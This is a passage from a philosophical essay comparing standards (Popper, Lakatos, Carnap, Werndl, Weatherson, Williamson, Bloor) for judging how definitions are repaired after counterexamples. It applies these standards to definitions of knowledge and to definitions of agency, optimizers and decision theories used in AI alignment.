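Nagel added a clause so that a marble in a bowl would not count as goal-directed, and Yudkowsky and Soares set aside decision problems that punish people for the theory they follow. Both repairs remove counterexamples, but we need a standard to judge whether either one also improves a concept. One standard, suggested by the history of the polyhedra, is whether a repair explains the failure, settles new cases and can still fail. Philosophers have proposed several others, which sometimes lead to opposite verdicts on the same repair.

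### Popper and the later Lakatos

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory has to be open to refutation. Redefining a word is an easy way to avoid refutation. Someone who holds that all swans are white can dismiss a black one by saying that swans are white by definition. To prevent such rescues, Popper proposed that anyone who changes a definition has changed the theory and must test the result as if it were new. By this rule, Delta could offer six definitions of "polyhedron" but had to admit that each one produced a different theorem.

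The rule requires honesty about what has changed, but we can't use it to decide which honest claims are worth having. "All swans outside Australia are white" is openly a new claim, and we can test it. The claim is false, because South America has a swan with a black neck, and it wouldn't explain anything about swans even if it were true.

In a 1970 essay, Lakatos moved from single theories to series of them, which he called research programmes. Members of a programme agree not to give up its "hard core", and when something goes wrong they revise the assumptions around it. In *Reconstructing Lakatos*, Motterlini finds the same pattern in Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics, where people direct refutations at auxiliary lemmas to save the core of their research. In Lakatos's later account, a revision is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if none of its new predictions succeeds, or if it doesn't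 follow from the programme's guiding idea.

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that place. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both repairs followed from Newton's theory and made a new prediction, so nobody could have told the good one from the bad one without observations.

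A definition of agency predicts little by itself, so this standard works best for definitions that belong to a larger argument. For example, the argument that different goals can earn the same reward in training led researchers to expect failures like the one in CoinRun, where programs ran skilfully past the coin. Nagel's clause led only to more judgments about whether pendulums and thermostats fit the definition.

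Paul Feyerabend objected that a programme in decline may recover, so researchers can't use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. They also choose their own hard core. If they put "rational agents maximize expected utility" there, they can blame every counterexample on some other assumption and protect the formalism for as long as they like.

### Replacing a concept or changing the subject

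Rudolf Carnap thought that some departures from ordinary usage are improvements. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he described "explication", in which an exact concept replaces a vague one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems) and as simple as the other requirements allow. It can be less similar to the old concept if that makes it more fruitful. People once counted whales as fish because they live in the sea and are shaped like fish, but zoologists can say much more about a class of fish that excludes whales.

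By Carnap's standard, other benefits can outweigh a definition's conflict with ordinary usage. Dovetail could defend counting balls in valleys as optimizing systems this way, since mathematicians already have general results about attractors.

P. F. Strawson replied, in a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, that such a replacement changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and an exact substitute does not resolve the puzzle. Strawson compared it to offering a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool such as a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for a microscope.

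Which of them is right depends on the question being asked. A researcher who wants to know which programs will pursue the wrong goal in a new setting can use a special concept and ignore the everyday one. But Filan asked whether a liver optimizes its owner's income, and Flint's replacement doesn't answer that question. Strawson's objection also applies when someone proves a result about the new concept and then reports it using the old word.

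Mathematicians have had this trouble with their own concepts. They used to think of a continuous curve as one without jumps, and expected it to have a tangent everywhere except at a few isolated points, such as sharp corners. André-Marie Ampère published a supposed proof of this in 1806. *Mathematical Monsters* (Aberdein, 2019) recounts how mathematicians from the 1830s onwards found functions that are continuous everywhere but have a tangent nowhere. The exact concepts of continuity and tangency did not fit together as the informal ones had. The logician Solomon Feferman, whom Aberdein quotes, accepts that such monsters make rigorous proof necessary, but adds that if the proofs themselves produce monsters, we should look more closely at the significance of what they prove.

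Mathematicians kept the exact definition of continuity because they could do so much else with it, which Carnap called fruitfulness. Anyone who wants others to accept an odd verdict about agency should be able to name comparable achievements for the definition behind it.

### Justifications other than proof

Lakatos thought the best definitions are those a proof requires. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, tested this on ten definitions of randomness from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Only one of the ten was justified in this way. Werndl found three other kinds of justification, and thinks all of them can be reasonable.

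Some definitions capture an informal idea that helps us understand the natural world. Others are equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already value. A power series in x, for example, has a radius of convergence R, the distance from its centre within which it adds up to a finite value. Textbooks often define R by a formula that uses only the coefficients aₖ:

R = 1 / lim sup |aₖ|^(1/k)

For 1 + 2x + 4x² + 8x³ + …, the k-th root of the k-th coefficient is always 2, so R is 1/2. Mathematicians accept this formula, despite its lack of intuitive appeal, because it always gives the right distance. A third kind of definition omits a redundant condition. Measure theory uses families of sets that are closed under complements, countable unions and countable intersections. The last condition follows from the other two, because the intersection of the sets is the complement of the union of their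 complements, and many authors therefore leave it out.

Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the one definition that a proof did require, is also justified because it captures an idea about randomness. It measures how much information a system produces at each step, which is 1 bit for tosses of a fair coin and log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, for rolls of a fair die. Equivalent systems must have the same entropy, so the coin and die systems are not equivalent. This settled a conjecture that an older test could not, because that test did not distinguish the two systems.

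Werndl warns against mistaking one justification for another. One definition of a Bernoulli system, the mathematical counterpart of independent die rolls, has two conditions. The first says that certain events at different times are independent, and some philosophers have argued on that basis that the definition captures randomness. Werndl's counterexample is a cube of points that the system stretches, cuts and restacks horizontally at each step, without ever changing a point's height. Whether a point is in the left or right half varies like a coin toss, so the first condition holds. But the system isn't a Bernoulli system, and anyone who knows a point's height can predict its height forever. The first condition alone therefore doesn't explain why anyone would choose the whole definition.

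Defenders of expected utility risk the same mistake with completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs the axiom, but that is no reason to think completeness is part of what people mean by rationality.

In a companion study of chaos, *The Formulation and Justification of Mathematical Definitions Illustrated By Deterministic Chaos* (2009), Werndl calls Lakatos's account both limited and misguided. But she agrees with him that monster-barring and exception-barring are inferior ways of handling counterexamples, because they ignore how the proof works. She considers a justification reasonable only if the conjecture, idea or condition behind it is valuable. This standard is hard to apply outside mathematics because she leaves open what makes these valuable in general, and someone devoted to a formalism will tend to value whatever preserves it.

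### When theory may overrule intuition

Philosophers often drop a theory of knowledge or causation as soon as it conflicts with a clear intuition about a case. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, points out that ethicists are slower to drop a theory. Most people feel that it is wrong to punish the innocent even when doing so would maximize happiness, but few philosophers think this immediately refutes utilitarianism. Weatherson thinks the ethicists' approach is better, because we can learn from a good enough theory that an intuition is mistaken.

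He judges a theory by how many intuitions it respects, whether its consequences are acceptable, whether it picks out something theoretically significant, and how simple it is. It also helps if we can explain why the mistaken intuition seemed right. Gilbert Ryle, for instance, thought that scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, since it would be odd to call it either. Paul Grice explained the oddness by a general feature of conversation. We seldom call an action voluntary unless we have a reason to raise the matter, usually a suspicion that someone did wrong. That explanation had independent support, and it let "voluntary" keep a simple meaning.

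One objection, close to Strawson's, is that a theorist who overrules our use of a word has only given it a new meaning. Weatherson replies that a word refers to whichever property best combines "naturalness" (how simple and significant the property is) with fit to our usage. People can therefore misuse their own words. Those who said that whales are fish said something false, rather than something true in a slightly different language.

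This doesn't let defenders of a formalism ignore every counterexample. Weatherson insists that a theory which conflicts with nearly all our intuitions is false, however systematic it is. A theory that counts every rock and every twitching robot as a rational agent conflicts with too many intuitions for its simplicity to justify it.

*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023), a draft chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), gives a different reason to distrust a perfect fit. People judge cases by heuristics, quick methods that usually work but sometimes mislead everyone in the same way, so repeating a thought experiment with more people won't expose the error. Even if each verdict is probably right, a long list of verdicts probably contains an error. With 30 independent verdicts that are each 95 per cent reliable, the chance that all are correct is 0.95³⁰,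 or about 21 per cent.

Williamson compares the philosopher's problem to fitting a curve to measurements. Suppose that y is really equal to x, and that someone measures it correctly at x = 0, 1 and 3, but records 3 instead of 2 at x = 2. This curve passes through all four points:

y = x − x(x − 1)(x − 3)/2

At x = 5 it predicts −15. The best-fitting straight line, y = 1.1x + 0.1, misses every point but predicts 5.6, much closer to the true value of 5. The bad measurement is also the point furthest from the line, which gives us a reason to check it. Scientists call the first result overfitting. A definition with a clause for every awkward verdict can be criticized for the same reason.

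It is hard to tell when a definition has too many clauses. Williamson admits that philosophers can seldom count the adjustable parts of a theory, and that the count is only a rough guide even in science. A sine wave has fewer adjustable numbers than a cubic curve (three rather than four), but it can fit all sorts of data if it oscillates fast enough. Adding a part can also be progress, as when Saul Kripke introduced a parameter for possible worlds into the semantics of necessity and possibility. People with a favourite definition can also use the warning about overfitting as an excuse to dismiss a counterexample as noise, so they need some reason to doubt the verdict other than its effect on the definition.

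### The definition of knowledge after 1963

Weatherson and Williamson both draw on attempts to define knowledge. A standard definition was justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to it. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet most people deny that it is knowledge.

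Philosophers proposed many further conditions, and critics found problems with each. Several of their cases concern Henry, who is looking at a real barn in an area full of convincing barn fronts. He believes it is a barn, but many people think he doesn't know that it is.

| Proposed condition | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The person did not reason from anything false | Henry simply sees the barn, without reasoning from a falsehood |
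| The fact caused the belief | The real barn caused Henry's belief |
| The person would not hold the belief if it were false | If the barn is red and no fake could be red, Henry knows that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn |
| No further truth would undermine the justification | A witness saw Tom steal a book and seems to know it, although Tom's mother, a habitual liar, has blamed an imaginary twin |

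The first two conditions admit too much, and the fourth excludes too much. The third gives two verdicts that are hard to accept together. Williamson describes the effort to define knowledge as a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense. Philosophers added conditions with "and" or alternatives with "or", then found new counterexamples. He adds that the definitions became too complicated to be what ordinary speakers have in mind, since people use the word "know" quickly and easily.

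The record looks better by Popper's rule. Philosophers stated the conditions openly, and critics could refute them because the conditions also applied to cases that nobody had used to build them. Some conditions also had a rationale. For example, a belief seems less likely to be true by luck if the fact it describes caused it. Like Le Verrier's second planet, these repairs were reasonable proposals that turned out to be wrong. The record is therefore poor evidence that anyone was protecting a formula, and better evidence that adding conditions one at a time was not leading to a correct definition.

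Some of the verdicts may also have been mistaken. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that intuitions divide over whether Henry knows. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* describes a strong norm in epistemology that theories stay fairly close to people's judgments about cases, which leaves little room to treat such a judgment as an error.

Weatherson thinks the original definition of knowledge as justified true belief could be right, though perhaps not likely, because it is simple and its rivals are not. According to Williamson, anyone who blames a faulty heuristic for the verdict on Gettier's cases must identify the heuristic, show independently that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt at any of these tasks. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the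 definition had little intuitive support of its own, and that philosophers accepted it because it best explained the intuitions they had before Gettier. If so, the definition would lose its main support if it stopped fitting their intuitions.

Weatherson ends with an argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief, and he finds this argument compelling at first sight. Gettier's cases suggest that a belief can be justified and true in two quite different ways, either because the justification is connected with the truth or because the two coincide by luck. Justified true belief would then be a mixture of two things rather than a natural property. This objection rests on a fault that the counterexample reveals in the theory's structure, and not only on the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge.

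The bottle cap example similarly shows that a definition based on results does not distinguish bringing a state about from preserving it. Someone can see this difference without having a firm intuition about bottle caps.

### Social explanations, and criticism of Lakatos

None of these standards explains why one person bars a monster while another re-examines the proof. The sociologist David Bloor, in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), looks for the answer in social organisation. He argues that people make something a counterexample by treating it as one, much as a man becomes a knight by being knighted. He borrows the anthropologist Mary Douglas's theory, which links a society's structure to how it handles things that don't fit its categories. A close-knit group hostile to outsiders expels anomalies, which corresponds to monster-barring. A hierarchy finds them a place,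 as exceptions or after some adjustment. Competitive individuals see them as opportunities, and Bloor expects these people to use lemma-incorporation.

According to Aberdein's summary, Bloor regarded eighteenth-century universities as closed groups. The Prussian reforms of 1812 aimed to create a hierarchy, but by 1840 they had produced competition. The date of Seidel's 1847 paper on lemma-incorporation fits this timeline, although Bloor concedes that the paper was published in Munich, not in Prussia.

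The philosopher John Worrall objected in 1979 that mathematicians in the same circumstances work very differently. He quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand had the same schooling and influences, "and yet what a difference!" Aberdein answers that the two men had different networks of collaborators, and that Douglas's later theory allows individuals to react against their culture. That answer makes the theory harder to refute, because mathematicians may now either follow their culture or resist it. Jonquières is also an awkward case for the theory, because he barred some solids and adjusted others while living in one society.

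Even a correct explanation of why people favour a repair wouldn't tell us whether the repair is good. Bloor would reject this distinction, since he holds that mathematics is whatever results from negotiating such repairs. But people can't negotiate the number of edges on the nested cubes. No similar count constrains disputes about whether a thermostat is an agent, so social explanations may apply better to definitions of agency than to definitions of polyhedra. Testing that would require evidence about who chooses which response to a counterexample.

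In *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, Currie (1979) finds nothing in Lakatos's own standard that separates interesting concept-stretching from the merely vexatious kind, such as calling continuous functions polyhedra and demanding to know how many edges they have. He suggests only that interesting stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, and admits that this is hardly a satisfactory answer.

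He also observes that a theorem is easy to protect once its conditions exclude the counterexample. The picture frame can't refute a theorem about simple polyhedra, but we also can't use that theorem to draw conclusions about the frame. Similarly, if "goal-directed" requires planning, we can't use an argument about goal-directed systems to work out what harm a system without plans might do.

Currie's historical criticism concerns the example from which Lakatos dated the method. Lakatos had presented Seidel as having found the hidden lemma in a faulty proof by Cauchy. In a later paper, Lakatos argued that Cauchy had not made an ordinary mistake, because the theorem was true in the theory of the continuum Cauchy was using. If so, Seidel reinterpreted the proof within a different theory rather than simply repairing it. Feferman objected more broadly in 1978 that proofs and refutations account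 for only part of how mathematics develops, and Werndl's ten definitions support his objection.

### Is agency a natural kind?

Anyone who tries to fit a definition to every case assumes that the cases have something in common. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided, as the chemical elements do, and not just our interests. SJ Beard's 2026 post *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that "agent" is a useful label for a mixture of processes. Human behaviour comes from impulses, emotions and rules of thumb as well as plans, and calling a person an agent summarises this well enough for everyday purposes.

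Beard bases this view on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. According to Parfit, once we know how a person's present and past states are related, there is no deeper fact about whether it is the same person. Beard holds that once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there is no deeper fact about whether it is an agent. The mistake is to treat one simplified model, the utility maximizer, as what a real agent would be, and people and animals as imperfect versions of it.

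A description can be useful without being true. Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. That may have made them more careful, but it didn't change how the uranium behaved. Beard worries, however, that describing AI systems as goal-directed might influence how people build and train them.

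One reader objected that the post doesn't say what standard a natural kind has to meet. On a view going back to W. V. Quine, a concept qualifies if it is useful in science, and by that standard agency does as well as many concepts in biology. Beard granted that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either, since our interests help determine which boundaries we call clear. The same reader thought the post had attacked a theory of rationality rather than the concept of agency, because many accounts of agency never mention utility. Beard agreed that the two are different but suspected people often assume agents will try to become rational.

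Another reader argued that evolution makes agency a fairly natural concept for animals that move, sense things and handle them, even though a utility function describes those animals badly. A third pointed out that companies have economic reasons to build goal-directed systems. That is a good reason to have a concept of goal-directedness, whether or not it is a natural kind.

The kind of counterexample a definition faces may provide some evidence about the concept. Weatherson cites William Ramsey's test for cluster concepts, such as "game", which cover things that share enough features from a list without all sharing any one of them. If a concept is a cluster, it should be easy to find things that belong to it but lack some proposed condition, so most counterexamples should be false negatives. Nearly all counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are instead false positives. Definitions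 of agency face both kinds. The marble, the bottle cap and the twitching robot are false positives, and the soaring vulture and the person who can't choose between the egg and the album are false negatives. The test gives no clear answer here, perhaps because people use "agent" for several concepts. One of Beard's readers suggested this, noting that the word's senses in AI textbooks, ethics, finance and psychology don't point to a single concept.

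If Beard is right, a definition of agency can get some cases wrong without being defective. But bad definitions can be excused this way as easily as good ones. Beard compares agency to constructs such as money and weeds. No botanical property unites all weeds, but a gardener's definition of a weed can still be poor if it includes the lettuces the gardener is trying to grow. A definition of agency also needs a stated purpose that it can fail to serve.

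Defenders of a formalism might welcome Beard's conclusion because it gives them an excuse for counterexamples, but it also removes one of their best arguments. In Weatherson's account, we may accept a theory over our intuitions when doing so lets a word refer to a natural property. If no natural property is close to our use of "agent", we have much less reason to prefer the theory's classification of a ball in a valley to our own.

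### The six cases compared

The table gives one repair from each of the six attempts to define purposive systems, optimizers and agents.

| Definition | Counterexample | Response | What the repair rested on | New cases it decided | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose as plasticity and persistence | Marble in a bowl | Monster-barring: Nagel requires independent variables | Which variables the laws of physics connect | None securely, since the marble passes if the bowl is removable | A distinction that doesn't depend on which laws we know |
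| Optimizer defined by results | Bottle cap | New definition by Flint, with concept-stretching to include balls in valleys | The behaviour of whole systems after a disturbance | The one-way cap and the crab trap | An answer about parts, such as the liver |
| Optimizer defined by internal search | Humans, and the network that collects keys | Weaker condition: competent pursuit of a wrong goal replaces search | The steps of the argument about risk | Programs that ran past the coin | An explanation of why programs stay competent |
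| Agent relative to a description | Rock that blocks a pipe | Stronger condition: Kenton and colleagues require adaptation | Experiments that change what actions bring about | The liver and the Go player | The agency of most trained programs apart from their training |
| Agent as utility maximizer | Agent that can't rank the egg and the album | Lemma-incorporation: completeness becomes a condition | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Committees with vetoes, which it excludes | The claim that avoiding sure losses is enough |
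| Rational agent as follower of functional decision theory | Problems that punish the theory's followers | Exception-barring: only fair problems count | The fact that any theory can lose such problems | Newcomb's Revenge, which it excludes | A comparison that causal theorists would accept |

Popper would have little objection to Nagel's procedure, since Nagel stated the clause openly and Bedau could test it against the smashed bowl. The later Lakatos would be less satisfied, because the clause yielded no predictions about how such systems behave. Williamson's warning also applies to the attempts that followed, in which each new condition prompted a counterexample with a more elaborate pendulum.

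The standards differ more sharply on Flint's repair. It does well by the later Lakatos's standard, because it follows from the idea of resisting interference and distinguishes the crab trap from the closed box, a distinction nobody had asked for. By Carnap's standard, the replacement is fruitful for studying how systems settle into stable states. It is much less so for Filan's purpose of recognising an optimizer by inspecting a program, and there Strawson could fairly say that Flint had changed the subject.

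The move from search to goal misgeneralization meets Popper's standard, since researchers gave the wider concept a new name and tested it by experiment. It also does well by the standard in *Proofs and Refutations*, because it keeps the steps of the argument that don't need search. It does less well by Lakatos's later standard, because the older definition came with a prediction about when training would produce search, while the newer concept doesn't predict which goal a program will learn.

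Adding completeness as an axiom brings two of Popper's demands into conflict. The addition changes the claim openly, as he required. But he also wanted repairs to leave a theory no harder to refute, and a claim restricted to agents with complete preferences rules out less than the original. Lakatos's Teacher would accept the narrower claim because the proof uses the condition. Werndl's distinction explains how both reactions can be reasonable, since the axiom belongs in the theorem whether or not it belongs in an account of rationality.

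In decision theory, the disagreement is about how much weight intuitions should carry. Most people think it is irrational to take the box with the bomb. Under Weatherson's standard, we could reject that intuition in favor of functional decision theory if the theory were simpler and more systematic than its rivals and fit most other intuitions. Williamson would want independent evidence that the intuition comes from a faulty heuristic. But causal decision theory is also simple and systematic, and it fits the common intuition about the bomb. A defender of functional decision theory would therefore have to show that it does better on the remaining problems, and the two sides don't agree on which of those problems are fair.
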